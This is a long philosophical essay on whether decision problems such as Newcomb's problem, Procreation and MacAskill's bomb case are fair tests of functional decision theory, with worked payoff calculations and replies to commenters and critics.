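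With the usual stakes we can work out the limit. Let *r* be the probability that the agent is in Newcomb's Revenge rather than Newcomb's problem, and assume that she takes the $1,000 from Omicron in any case. Her policy for what looks like Newcomb's problem is then worth:

- one box: (1 − *r*) × $1,000,000 + *r* × $1,000
- both boxes: (1 − *r*) × $1,000 + *r* × $1,001,000

One-boxing is better as long as *r* is below about 49.97%. So FDT agents still one-box if they think Newcomb's problem is even slightly more likely than its revenge.

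Another commenter noticed that the condition also helps CDT agents. If Carl thinks he might be the simulation, he thinks leaving the $1,000 might *cause* the predictor to fill box B, so he has a causal reason to take one box as long as he cares about the real agent's winnings. FDT then no longer beats CDT in Newcomb's problem. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that a simulated agent would care about anybody else's money, and suggests stipulating that the simulation isn't conscious, so that Carl can rule out being one. If that is right, the CDT agent goes back to taking both boxes, but the FDT agent also loses this way of explaining why she should take one.

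### Procreation

Schwarz describes an agent who is deciding whether to have a child and knows that having one would make her life miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. She values existing, even if she is miserable. If FDT recommended against having children, she might well not exist, so according to FDT she should have a child. A CDT agent in her position stays childless and is much happier.

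The result depends on whether the father's theory stays the same when we change the child's. Suppose that a good life is worth 100 units, a miserable life 20 and not existing 0, and that fathers do what their theory recommends 90% of the time. The FDT agent reckons that if FDT recommends having children, she can expect 0.9 × 20 = 18. If it recommends against, she can expect 0.1 × 100 = 10. She has a child. Counting the chance of never existing, followers of the two theories can expect:

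| | Father always follows FDT | Father follows the same theory as the agent |
|---|---|---|
| FDT agent | 18 | 18 |
| CDT agent | 90 | 10 |

In Schwarz's Procreation problem, the father follows FDT whichever theory his child follows, as in the left-hand column. Every agent therefore has the same chance of existing, and those who exist get 100 for staying childless and 20 for having a child. So Procreation meets the policy-based definition of fairness, as the copy game does, and FDT agents do far worse than CDT agents. FDT agents would do better only if the would-be fathers of CDT agents followed CDT, since most of those men would stay childless.

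The problem depends on the father's behaviour as well as the agent's, but functional decision theorists can't call it unfair for that reason. Newcomb's problem also depends on the predictor's behaviour, and FDT's defenders accept this because her forecast depends on the same function as the agent's choice. The father's behaviour depends on that function too, so by the same standard they have to accept his role as well.

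In 2022 a commenter argued that Schwarz was comparing two different problems, because staying childless gives a CDT agent a good life but means that an FDT agent never exists. The argument assumes FDT's own way of working out what would follow from a choice. An FDT agent who already exists and stays childless by mistake gets the same good life as a CDT agent.

An earlier commenter thought the case inconsistent. Suppose the agent's father had a child if and only if she would. She has a child because otherwise she wouldn't exist. Her father must have had a child for the same reason, and so must his father. But somewhere in the line is an ancestor whose existence didn't depend on such a choice. He would have stayed childless to avoid the misery of having a child, so none of his descendants would exist to face the problem.

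Schwarz answered that he intended all his cases to be probabilistic, so nothing makes it impossible for CDT agents to do better. In the example with numbers, one father in ten ignores his theory, which is enough to start a family line even if the theory recommends against starting one. Another commenter objected that the father's existence, unlike his child's, did not depend on the father's choice, so their decisions weren't linked. Schwarz replied that the agent only has reason to believe her father faced the same choice, and he asked for a proper application of FDT in place of "hand-wavy remarks about entanglement". The agent's belief may need to be less than certain, but that doesn't make the case incoherent.

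### When the agent can simulate the predictor

"Agent Simulates Predictor" is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. The agent can simulate the predictor completely, but the predictor can't simulate her in detail and relies on a general understanding of how she reasons. According to Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*, Drescher proposed the problem on a private mailing list in April 2010, and Vladimir Slepnev (cousin_it) published it the following year.

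Before choosing, the agent runs this simulation and learns what the predictor did. She now regards the contents of box B as settled, so she takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves box B empty, so she gets $1,000. A simpler agent who can't run the simulation and just takes one box gets $1,000,000, so the extra computing power costs the first agent $999,000.

Drescher posed the puzzle as a problem for UDT. It is less clear what an FDT agent would do, because that depends on what she should suppose the predictor would calculate if her own procedure had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares leave this part of FDT open.

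People disagree about whether the problem is fair partly because the usual description doesn't say what the predictor does with an agent she can't figure out. Suppose she looks for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the agent will take one box. In the discussion under their own post, cousin_it guesses that she should leave box B empty if she finds no proof either way. Then an agent who takes one box by a simple rule gets the million, while one who does so after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow gets nothing. Their payoffs differ only because they reached the same choice in different ways, so the problem is unfair even in the policy-based sense.

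But if the two agents play the game many times and the predictor bases its forecasts on their records, it soon treats them the same. The game is then as fair as Newcomb's problem.

It also matters whether a calculation counts as an observation. A commenter under the same post argues that simulating the predictor is just like seeing into the boxes. On that view, an agent needs to plan a choice for each prediction she might discover, and the best plan is nearly always to take one box either way. Planning to do the opposite of the prediction is better only if the predictor would forecast one box for an agent with that plan with a probability above 1000/1001.

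Excluding the problem altogether would be a mistake, because ordinary bargaining can have the same structure. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. One player knows that her opponent can predict her perfectly, so she writes 9. The opponent foresees this and writes 1. The ability to predict therefore leaves the opponent with $1 and her with $9.

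### Whether unfair problems cancel out

If it is this hard to say which problems are unfair, perhaps we can count them all and let their biases cancel out. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* pairs each case of deception or favouritism with its mirror image. The mirror image of Newcomb's Revenge is "Newcomb's Apology", in which a predictor gives the million to people who would take one box in Newcomb's problem. An FDT agent then gets $1,001,000 and a CDT agent gets $1,000. Similarly, a predictor who gives a million to CDT agents has a counterpart who gives it to FDT agents.

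The author gives every problem a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and scores each theory by its weighted total:

| Problem | Weight | FDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | *N* | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | *R* | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | *A* | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Paying CDT agents | *C* | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Paying FDT agents | *F* | $1,000,000 | $0 |

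FDT's lead over CDT is therefore

$999,000 × *N* + $1,000,000 × (*A* − *R*) + $1,000,000 × (*F* − *C*).

If *A* equals *R* and *F* equals *C*, the other four problems cancel out, leaving only Newcomb's problem, and FDT wins. But the weights in each pair have to be equal or nearly equal. If Newcomb's problem has a weight of 0.2, its revenge 0.35, its apology 0.05 and the other two 0.2 each, CDT leads by $100,200. The less weight Newcomb's problem has, the smaller the imbalance needed to eliminate FDT's lead.

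The author's only reason for giving mirrored problems equal weight is that they are "in some sense symmetrical". If the weights measure how likely we are to meet each problem, there is no reason to expect them to be equal. For example, Bentham's Bulldog jokes that people who follow FDT around academic philosophers already lose utility, because the philosophers think them silly. People who follow CDT need not face as much ridicule. If the weights measure something else, the author has to say what it is and why it should be equal for both problems in a pair.

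The symmetry argument also depends on knowing which problem mirrors which. This is easy when a predictor pays the followers of a named theory, but for the copy game, Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't know how to identify the mirror problem in general.

Still, the author is right that Newcomb's problem doesn't cancel so easily. In its natural opposite, the predictor fills box B if she forecasts that the agent will take *both* boxes, so FDT and CDT agents both do that and get $1,001,000. An FDT agent therefore gets $999,000 more than a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem and the same amount in its opposite, because she changes her choice when the predictor's rule changes. This is a better argument for FDT than the claim that problems cancel out when nothing the agent does makes any difference.

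### Fair problems as trees

According to Rice's timeline, Daniel Hintze's 2014 dissertation, *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas*, compares EDT, CDT, UDT and FDT's predecessor, timeless decision theory, on Parfit's hitchhiker and a problem called the curious benefactor. Results on two problems can't settle which others are fair, though the dissertation's title suggests it might define a formal class of fair problems. Yudkowsky and Soares list the dissertation among their references and still ask for a formal criterion of fairness, so they evidently didn't think Hintze had supplied one.

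Abram Demski, who defends FDT against MacAskill, proposes using single-player extensive-form games instead. Demski argues that we can't express an unfair problem in this setting, so we don't need a definition of fairness. cousin_it had already used such games as a simple model of UDT.

An extensive-form game is a tree of possible moves in which every path ends in a payoff. A random event, such as a coin toss, determines the next branch at a chance node, and the player chooses it at a decision node. Decision nodes she can't tell apart form an "information set", and she must follow the same rule at all of them. The solution is the strategy with the highest expected payoff over the whole tree.

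For Newcomb's problem with a flawless simulation, the tree looks like this:

- The simulated agent takes one box, so box B is full.
  - The real agent takes one box: $1,000,000
  - The real agent takes both: $1,001,000
- The simulated agent takes both, so box B is empty.
  - The real agent takes one box: $0
  - The real agent takes both: $1,000

The three decision nodes are in one information set because the agent can't tell what is in box B or whether she is the simulation. If she doesn't randomise, she makes the same choice each time, so the only possible payoffs are $1,000,000 and $1,000. Randomising doesn't help, because if she takes one box with probability *q* at each node, her expected payoff is *q* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000. This is highest when *q* is 1, so she takes one box.

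We can't draw the alphabet dilemma as such a tree. An agent who takes the amber box follows the "amber" branch to a payoff, and the tree can't record whether she chose the box alphabetically or because she wanted the $10. For the same reason, every tree automatically satisfies policy-based fairness.

The copy game is harder to represent. If we draw Fiona's copy as a chance node that leads to red, the solution is to press green, but the tree leaves out that her copy would then press green too. If we draw the copy as another decision node for the player, every player plays against herself, as in Garrabrant's version, and Fiona has no special disadvantage. Neither tree shows a game that Fiona loses and Carl wins. We face the same choice of node for the father in Schwarz's example.

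A single-player tree also can't represent an opponent with goals of her own, so a blackmailer has to be modelled as a fixed set of responses. cousin_it also thinks the model can't capture Agent Simulates Predictor, where the agent is uncertain about the result of a calculation. A chance node can represent a coin toss, but its meaning is less clear for a digit of pi that the agent could work out, because one of the branches is then mathematically impossible. A commenter did draw a tree for Agent Simulates Predictor, but conceded that such diagrams don't settle the underlying question without a theory of how to draw them.

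In Newcomb's problem, the solution depends on how the decision tree is drawn. A causal decision theorist can start the tree with a chance node at which box B is full with probability *p*, followed by the agent's only choice. Taking both boxes then pays $1,000 more whether or not box B is full, so the agent should now take both under the same rule for solving trees.

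## Whether a prediction error makes the bomb case unfair

The copy game and Procreation are hard to classify because somebody else in them follows FDT whatever theory the player follows. The bomb case has nobody like that. Its predictor, like Newcomb's, makes a forecast about whoever will face the boxes, but this time she is wrong. To tell whether her mistake makes the case unfair, we need to know exactly what she was trying to forecast.

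### What the predictor forecasts

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees when she chooses, and an FDT agent's choice depends on what the simulated agent sees.

The simulated agent may see an empty Left box. If so, she takes it because it is free, and the predictor leaves the real box empty. A real agent who nevertheless finds a bomb there can infer that the predictor made a mistake. The predictor forecast only her response to an empty box, so her response to the bomb has no bearing on the forecast. An FDT agent therefore takes Right, as a commenter under MacAskill's post pointed out. The objection to FDT fails in this version of the case, but it still applies if the simulated agent sees a bomb.

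The simulated agent might instead see whatever the real one is going to see. Another commenter noticed that this is circular. The predictor can't know whether the real agent will see a bomb until she has made her forecast, and she can't make her forecast until she knows what the agent will see. For some agents either forecast would come true, and for others neither would:

| If she sees a bomb | If Left is empty | Forecasts that would come true |
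|---|---|---|
| Takes Left | Takes Left | "Left" only |
| Takes Right | Takes Right | "Right" only |
| Takes Right | Takes Left | Either |
| Takes Left | Takes Right | Neither |

Most people would take Left if it were empty and Right if Left held a bomb, so either forecast would be correct about them. If the predictor forecasts "Left" in such cases, these people find Left empty and take it for free, and an FDT agent has no reason to act differently. If she forecasts "Right", they find a bomb in Left and pay $100 to take Right, and an FDT agent does better by being disposed to take Left even if it holds a bomb.

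Left is open, so the agent could see the bomb without a note, but the note makes the problem worse by letting her react to the forecast itself. An agent who always does the opposite of what she reads will take Left if the note says "Right" and Right if it says "Left". A predictor who always leaves a truthful note is wrong about this agent every time, so the predictor can't have a failure rate of one in a trillion trillion for every agent.

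A commenter under *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), a defence of the theory, calculated how much this rules out. Let *p* be the probability that the predictor leaves a note, and *t* the probability that a note she leaves is truthful. She is wrong about the contrary agent whenever she leaves a truthful note, which happens with probability *p* × *t*. For her error rate to be below 10⁻²⁴ for every agent, *p* × *t* must be below 10⁻²⁴.

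Lying doesn't help the predictor, because an obedient agent does whatever the note forecasts. If she expects Left but writes "Right", this agent takes Right and her prediction is wrong. So *p* × (1 − *t*) must also be below 10⁻²⁴. Adding the two conditions gives *p* < 2 × 10⁻²⁴, so a predictor this accurate would almost never leave a note, true or false.

The commenter concludes that an FDT agent should take Left if there is no note, but Right if a note forecasts Right. The agent would then do the same as everyone else on seeing the bomb. This conclusion depends on how often the predictor errs in the very rare cases where she leaves a note, and MacAskill gives only an overall error rate.

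A later version avoids these difficulties. Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, drops the note and makes both boxes transparent. The predictor forecasts what the agent would do *on seeing a bomb in Left*. If she expects the agent to take Right, she puts a bomb in Left, and if she expects the agent to take Left, she leaves it empty. Her failure rate in that situation is one in a trillion trillion. Schmied also replaces the $100 fee with a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up, but the fee works equally well and is easier to calculate with.

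The predictor now asks only what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. Every agent has one answer to that question, so there is always one correct forecast. Suppose an agent would take Left if she saw a bomb and Right if she didn't. The predictor correctly forecasts that she would take Left on seeing a bomb, and leaves Left empty. She then sees no bomb and needlessly pays $100 to take Right, but the forecast is still correct because it covered only what she would do on seeing a bomb. Drescher's transparent boxes avoid the paradox in the same way, because the predictor there asks only what the agent would do on seeing both boxes full.

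Schmied's predictor could study the agent's brain instead of running a simulation. An FDT agent would still take Left as long as the prediction depended on the same function as the agent's choice. The restated case therefore doesn't depend on a separate reply to MacAskill, which is that the agent who sees the bomb may be the predictor's simulation.

### Whom the predictor gets wrong

Let *e*(*A*) be the probability that the predictor makes a mistake about an agent who runs algorithm *A*. In the restated case, the outcome depends on the agent's policy and on whether the forecast is correct:

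| If she sees a bomb | If Left is empty | Correct forecast | Mistaken forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes Left | Takes Left | Pays nothing | Burns |
| Takes Right | Takes Left | Pays $100 | Pays nothing |
| Takes Right | Takes Right | Pays $100 | Pays $100 |
| Takes Left | Takes Right | Pays $100 | Burns |

Two algorithms with the same policy belong in the same row, and they face the same chances of each outcome if the predictor is equally likely to be wrong about both. The bomb case therefore has policy-based fairness if *e*(*A*) depends only on *A*'s policy. If the predictor errs more often about one algorithm than about another with the same policy, the case is unfair, except to agents who take Right whatever they see, because they pay $100 whether or not the predictor errs.

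A predictor's mistake alone doesn't make the bomb case unfair. Newcomb's predictor misjudges one in every hundred one-boxers, who then find box B empty, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't think that makes Newcomb's problem unfair. The bomb case would be unfair if followers of one theory were more likely to be unlucky than other people who would do the same things.

In the simplest version, *e*(*A*) is 10⁻²⁴ for every algorithm. An agent who would take Left burns once in a trillion trillion cases, whether she would take it because she follows FDT, because she is left-handed, or because she memorised the answer from a book. This version is fair, and it is also the natural reading of MacAskill's original story, because a simulation copies whatever procedure the agent uses. If the simulation fails only through accidents, such as a cosmic ray hitting the computer, there is no reason to expect those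 accidents to affect FDT agents more often than others.

But the failure rate could also be an average over everyone the predictor has ever forecast. Suppose she is never wrong about anyone except FDT agents, whom she gets wrong half the time, and that only two in every 10²⁴ of her subjects are FDT agents. Her overall failure rate is then

2 × 10⁻²⁴ × ½ = 10⁻²⁴,

exactly as in the story. An FDT agent who would take Left on seeing a bomb burns half the time, while an agent who has memorised the same policy never burns. This version is plainly unfair.

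It doesn't give FDT's defenders much of an answer to MacAskill, because the FDT agent would no longer take Left. If she knows that the predictor does no better than a coin toss with agents like her, she won't accept an even chance of burning to death to save $100. She would take Left only if she mistook the predictor's average error rate for the rate that applied to her. In that case, the problem would also fail Yudkowsky and Soares's requirement that the agent's beliefs be accurate.

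A well-informed FDT agent takes Left only if the predictor is extremely good at forecasting her in particular. The predictor's error rate might still differ slightly between algorithms. For example, it could err about FDT agents once in 10²⁴ cases and about agents with a memorised list once in 10³⁰. Strictly speaking, that would be unfair. But if we made the two rates equal, the FDT agent would still take Left, and MacAskill would have the same complaint.

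The predictor can also be more accurate about some policies than others without making the case unfair. Suppose a fraud who can't predict anything puts a bomb in Left for everybody. She is wrong about every agent who would take Left on seeing the bomb and right about all the others. Few agents would choose to burn to death, so she could still be wrong very rarely. If only one agent in a trillion trillion takes Left, she has the same failure rate as MacAskill's predictor.

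The predictor's errors depend only on the agent's policy, so this case is fair. It is also fatal to anyone who takes Left. But an FDT agent who knows how the fraud works takes Right, because there will be a bomb whatever the agent's decision procedure outputs. MacAskill's objection works only if the predictor is rarely wrong about agents who would take Left, and a good overall record doesn't establish that. Schmied gives the failure rate for an agent who sees a bomb, and we can read it as applying to agents who would take Left too.

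### What the agent knows

The agent in the bomb case seems to meet the requirement of accurate beliefs. She correctly believes that there is a bomb in Left, and in MacAskill's version she has also read a true note saying so. She also correctly believes that the predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Being the victim of one of those errors doesn't make her wrong about the rate, just as winning a lottery doesn't make the winner wrong about the odds.

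The agent knows the predictor's failure rate only because MacAskill stipulates it, and she couldn't have learned it from experience. A predictor who had made one forecast every second since the Big Bang would have made about 4 × 10¹⁷, less than a millionth of the number needed to expect a single failure. Some failures would also go unnoticed. If the predictor wrongly expects a cautious agent to take Left, the predictor leaves that box empty, the agent takes it for free, and nobody learns that the agent would have avoided a bomb.

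A commenter under MacAskill's post thinks an agent who sees the bomb is more likely to have been misinformed about the predictor than to have encountered such a rare mistake. Some arithmetic supports this. Suppose that, before seeing the boxes, an agent who would take Left thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the predictor is a fraud who plants a bomb for everyone. Her chance of seeing a bomb planted by a fraud is then about 10⁻⁹, and her chance of seeing one because a real predictor made a mistake is about 10⁻²⁴. Once she sees a bomb, the odds that the predictor is a fraud are about 10¹⁵ to 1.

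An FDT agent may still take Left even when she is almost certain that the predictor is a fraud. She keeps counting the possibilities in which she would have seen an empty box, so she uses the probability of fraud from before she looked. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, and she thinks burning to death is as bad as losing $10 million. The chance of fraud then adds only about one cent to the expected cost of being disposed to take Left, and that disposition nearly always saves her $100, so she takes Left.

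The agent would take Right if her initial doubt were greater than about 1 in 100,000. A commenter under *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues that even a tiny uncertainty about the set-up makes Left too dangerous. With these numbers, a doubt of 1 in 10,000 would be enough to do that, but a doubt of one in a billion would not.

Schmied adds that anyone who met the bomb in real life should rethink all her assumptions and wonder whether she had gone mad, but that a hypothetical problem fixes what the agent believes. Yudkowsky and Soares's requirement supports the same conclusion. The problem isn't fair if the agent is wrong about the predictor, and burning to death then needn't count against her decision theory. But if she is right, we can't defend her choice by supposing that she ought to doubt what she believes about the predictor.

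### A blackmailer who makes mistakes

Yudkowsky and Soares had already described an FDT agent who suffers because of a predictor's mistake. In their mechanical blackmail problem, an FDT agent who gets a letter by mistake still refuses to pay the $1,000, "even though she knows that the blackmailer predicted wrongly", and loses $1,000,000.

The bomb case has almost the same structure. The lit bomb corresponds to the letter, the $100 to the $1,000 demand, and burning to death to the loss of $1,000,000. In both cases the predictor threatens only agents she expects to pay, and the FDT agent refuses to pay because agents who refuse rarely face the threat. Armstrong's *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* similarly describes disputes over cases like this as the old question of whether to pay a blackmailer.

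An FDT agent refuses as long as the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than 0.1% of refusers. That threshold holds only if she never overlooks an agent who would have paid. If she overlooked 20% of such agents, they would lose only $800 on average, and the threshold would drop to 0.08%. An FDT agent would then pay Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmailer, who wrongly threatens about 0.09% of refusers.

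One of the paper's figures doesn't fit the 0.1% threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the agent pays if the chance of error is 0.011%, but at that rate refusing costs only $110 on average, so she should refuse. They probably meant 0.11%, which would make the average cost of refusing $1,100. They make a similar slip elsewhere, giving an EDT agent's expected payoff from one-boxing as $999,000 instead of $990,000.

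Yudkowsky and Soares count mechanical blackmail as a success for FDT even when the blackmailer errs, so they can't dismiss the bomb case as unfair just because its predictor errs. The blackmailer wants money and has a reason to leave refusers alone, whereas MacAskill's predictor is dead and wants nothing, but their definition of fairness doesn't mention the predictor's motives. And by the time an agent receives the blackmail letter, the program is already running and the blackmailer can't stop it, so refusing no longer deters her either.

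### Rare cases and unfair ones

Some people still call the bomb case unfair because it almost never happens. A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* estimates that it occurs in about 0% of futures and notes that the agent does well in all the others.

Others disagree, including some of FDT's defenders. In another online discussion of the case, a critic and a defender both called it fair. The defender argued that followers of every theory enter the problem on the same terms, but thought it unfair to blame FDT for the result. MacAskill doesn't discuss whether the case is fair. He complains that Yudkowsky and Soares can't define the class of fair problems or explain why that class is interesting.

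Under the policy-based definition, the defender is right. How rarely something happens doesn't affect whether two algorithms with the same policy face the same chances. The case would stay fair even if the predictor's error rate rose from one in a trillion trillion to one in ten, as long as she was equally accurate about everybody with the same policy. The alphabet dilemma is unfair even though nothing improbable happens in it.

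A lit bomb is improbable only for some agents. An agent who would take Right on seeing a lit bomb will almost always see one. That is why CDT agents nearly always lose $100 in this problem. FDT's defenders count that loss in their theory's favour, so they can't also dismiss the lit bomb as too far-fetched when an FDT agent faces it.

An agent who would take Left is still extremely unlikely to find a bomb there, but we can change the numbers to make this quite likely. Another commenter under MacAskill's post thinks the case exploits a bias, because people are bad at judging tiny chances of terrible outcomes. The commenter suggests that most people wouldn't press a button that gave them $100 and had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death. To avoid the bias, the commenter proposes replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and perhaps making the predictor less accurate.

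Suppose she errs 5% of the time. Assuming that everyone takes Left when it is empty, the average losses are:

- agents who would take Left on seeing the fine: 0.05 × $1,000 = $50
- agents who would take Right on seeing it: 0.95 × $100 = $95

An FDT agent would take Left. One in twenty such agents therefore finds a fine in the box and knowingly pays $1,000 when she could have paid $100. The case is not far-fetched, and she violates Guaranteed Payoffs as clearly as the agent who burns. People may well find her choice easier to accept. If so, some of the force of MacAskill's example comes from the horror of burning to death, but his principle applies equally to small and large losses.

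In comments on MacAskill's post, Demski defends choosing Left without calling the case unfair. Demski writes that FDT "rejects" decision problems that are improbable by their own description, meaning that an FDT agent weights the bad outcome at only one in a trillion trillion when choosing a strategy. Demski compares the agent at the bomb to a gambler who has just lost a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour. The loss doesn't show that she was wrong to bet. Another commenter, who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, compares MacAskill's objection to calling plane crash victims morons for boarding a plane that would crash.

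Both comparisons leave out that MacAskill's agent can see the bomb before she takes either box. The gambler didn't know she would lose when she placed her bet, and the passengers didn't know their plane would crash when they boarded. MacAskill's agent is more like a passenger who sees from the gate that the plane's engine is on fire and boards anyway because planes nearly always arrive safely. Demski's comparison holds only if we treat the agent as having placed her bet before the predictor made the forecast, even though she can still take either box.

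## Whether the problem starts before the prediction or at the lit bomb

The agent at the bomb resembles a gambler who has already placed her bet, but only if her problem starts before the forecast. Her policy then nearly always saves her $100, and finding the lit bomb is terrible luck. If the problem starts when she looks into the box, she is choosing between two certain outcomes, burning to death and paying $100.

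We can call these the full problem and the truncated problem. Even if we agree that the bomb case is fair, we still have to decide which one to use. Yudkowsky and Soares require the outcome to depend only on the agent's behaviour "in the dilemma at hand", but they don't specify when a dilemma starts.

### What each choice costs

Let *e* be the predictor's error rate, 10⁻²⁴, and let *D* be the number of dollars whose loss would be as bad for the agent as burning to death. Assume that everyone takes Left when it is empty.

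In the full problem, an agent who would take Left on seeing a bomb loses *D* only if the forecast is mistaken. An agent who would take Right pays $100 unless the forecast is mistaken and Left is empty, a tiny chance that Schmied also allows for. In the truncated problem the bomb is already there, so an agent who takes Left loses *D* and one who takes Right pays $100.

| Choice on seeing the bomb | Average cost in the full problem | Cost in the truncated problem |
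|---|---|---|
| Left | *e* × *D* | *D* |
| Right | $100 × (1 − *e*) | $100 |
| Left is better if | *D* is below about $10²⁶ | *D* is below $100 |

In the full problem, the threshold is the value of *D* at which *e* × *D* equals $100 × (1 − *e*), so *D* = $100/*e* − $100. That is $100 less than $10²⁶, or roughly a trillion years of the world's present economic output.

Another way to understand the figure is to imagine a trillion trillion agents with each policy. Of those who would take Left, one burns on average and the others pay nothing. Of those who would take Right, all but about one pay $100, for a total of $10²⁶. At the threshold, one death is exactly as bad as losing that total. But MacAskill's story has only one agent, who can save at most $100.

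The predictor is also far more accurate than it needs to be for Left to be better in the full problem. If the agent thinks burning to death is as bad as losing $10 million, an error rate below about 1 in 100,000 is enough. In the truncated problem, no level of accuracy would make Left better, because the error rate doesn't affect the outcome of either choice.

### A fair problem that FDT agents lose

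The truncated problem passes the fairness test under both the policy-based and the act-based definitions. The agent can observe only one thing, a lit bomb in Left. Anyone who takes Left loses *D* and anyone who takes Right loses $100, whatever procedure led them to that choice. The agent's beliefs are also accurate, since she knows where the bomb is and how it got there.

FDT agents do much worse than CDT or EDT agents in the truncated problem, which starts at the lit bomb. The later start doesn't change what an FDT agent does, because she still considers what the predictor would have done if her procedure had a different output. She takes Left and, if *D* is $10 million, loses $9,999,900 more than an agent who takes Right. This isn't bad luck, because every FDT agent in the truncated problem loses the same amount. If the truncated problem is a proper test, Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong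 that no known fair problem systematically gives FDT agents less utility. The functional decision theorists' definition of fairness doesn't rule the problem out, so they need another reason to reject it as a test.

The definition also can't distinguish the truncated problem from one that FDT agents handle well. If somebody plants a bomb in Left for everyone, without predicting anything, and tells the agent so, the possible losses are again *D* and $100, but an FDT agent takes Right. In the comments under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski points out that CDT and EDT agents would treat the two problems as the same, while an FDT agent would treat them as radically different.

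We can truncate FDT's successes in the same way. In the table below, the blackmailer wrongly threatens 0.09% of refusers, the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem judges promises correctly 99% of the time, and burning to death is as bad as losing $10 million. EDT agents get the same results as CDT agents.

| Problem | From before the forecast | From the agent's observation |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent boxes, seen full | FDT $990,010, CDT $11,000 | FDT $1,000,000, CDT $1,001,000 |
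| Parfit's hitchhiker, already in the city | FDT $989,010, CDT $10,000 | FDT $999,000, CDT $1,000,000 |
| Blackmail, letter received | FDT −$900, CDT −$1,000 | FDT −$1,000,000, CDT −$1,000 |
| Bomb, seen lit | FDT almost $0, CDT −$100 | FDT −$10,000,000, CDT −$100 |

FDT agents win every comparison in the middle column and lose every one in the right column. They lose those even when they haven't been unlucky. For example, an FDT hitchhiker gets to the city 99 times in 100, and each time she pays $1,000 that a CDT agent in the city would keep.

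Yudkowsky and Soares themselves begin the blackmail problem after the letter has arrived and ask whether the agent should pay, but they compare the theories by what agents can expect before the blackmailer makes her forecast. They accept that an FDT agent may get little utility in the world she actually observes.

### Demski's construction principle

Demski argues against using the truncated problem as a test, on the grounds that anyone who poses a decision problem should be able to describe a procedure that would reliably bring agents into the situation. Demski calls this procedure the problem's construction and judges agents by how well they do across all of it.

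In the bomb case, the predictor constructs the problem by forecasting how the agent would respond to a bomb and then either planting one in Left or leaving Left empty. MacAskill describes the case from the point of view of someone who has already seen the result. But his description includes the predictor's failure rate, so Demski thinks we are entitled to count the other possible results.

Suppose an experimenter tries to stage the truncated problem to learn what FDT agents do in front of a lit bomb. If she plants the bomb herself and admits it, they take Right like everyone else. If she plants it and claims that a nearly perfect predictor did, the test fails the requirement that agents have accurate beliefs. If she uses a real predictor and waits for a mistake, she will need about 10²⁴ trials on average before an FDT agent finds a bomb, while a CDT agent will almost certainly find one on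 the first trial.

Every agent would reach a lit bomb if each had to keep playing until she saw one, with the game ending after that choice. An agent who would take Left plays about 10²⁴ free rounds and then burns. An agent who would take Right pays $100, almost certainly in the first round, and stops. If the agent cares about her total loss, she now loses *D* with a policy of taking Left and $100 with a policy of taking Right, so an FDT agent takes Right and does as well as a CDT agent.

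If the predictor never erred, an agent who would take Left would never face a lit bomb. Demski says the construction breaks for such agents, and thinks this can count in a theory's favour, because following the theory makes a bad situation impossible.

But MacAskill asks what a person should do, and a person in front of a bomb has to choose even if nobody could have reliably put her there. Demski's principle is more convincing as a rule for comparing theories experimentally than as advice to her.

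The principle also requires us to decide where a construction starts. A commenter under MacAskill's post, the one who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, writes that we should expect an FDT agent to do well from the "natural" starting point, though not from every one. In the bomb case it seems natural to start just before the forecast. It is less clear what to do if the predictor first tosses a coin. On heads, she runs the usual bomb game. On tails there is no bomb, but she fines the agent $300 if she forecasts that the agent would have taken Left on seeing a bomb after heads. Ignoring her tiny error rate, the average costs are:

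- counting from before the toss: $150 for an agent who would take Left, $50 for one who would take Right
- counting from after the coin lands heads: $0 for an agent who would take Left, $100 for one who would take Right

Both starting points come before the forecast, and an agent who sees the bomb knows that the coin landed heads. Yet the best policy is to take Right when judged from the earlier point and Left when judged from the later one. Demski's principle rules out starting at the bomb, but it isn't enough to choose between these two points.

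### The gambler who can still back out

The agent at the bomb still has a decision to make, unlike Demski's gambler, who has just lost a good bet. The commenter who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a bet in which the gambler also still has a decision to make.

A good predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin, staking $2 against her $1. Whoever loses can refuse to pay. If the predictor loses, he pays only if he predicts that the agent would have paid had she lost. The bet doesn't affect the rest of her life. She calls heads, the coin lands tails, and she has to decide whether to hand over her dollar.

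At that point she knows that paying costs $1 and refusing costs nothing, so by MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs she should refuse. But the predictor will foresee this and won't pay agents who follow the principle, so they get nothing from the bet however the coin lands. Agents who would pay gain $2 half the time and lose $1 half the time, an average gain of 50 cents.

This is closer to the bomb case because the agent makes her choice after learning that she has lost. Many people would think she should pay. But that might be because she agreed to the bet, whereas MacAskill's agent didn't agree to anything and may not have known about the forecast until she found the boxes. For the bet to be a fair comparison, the predictor would have to enter people without asking them, and the agent would have to feel no obligation to pay. The averages would be the same, but fewer people might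 think she should pay.

### Avocado and hummus

Demski compares theories by prior expected utility, the expected utility of a policy given the probabilities that held before the agent observed anything. MacAskill finds it striking that Yudkowsky and Soares's paper never mentions this standard. Demski replies that they concentrated on harder cases, in which agents are uncertain about logic and it is unclear what prior expected utility would be. But Demski agrees that they should have included a simple setting in which fairness has an exact definition and FDT agents do best.

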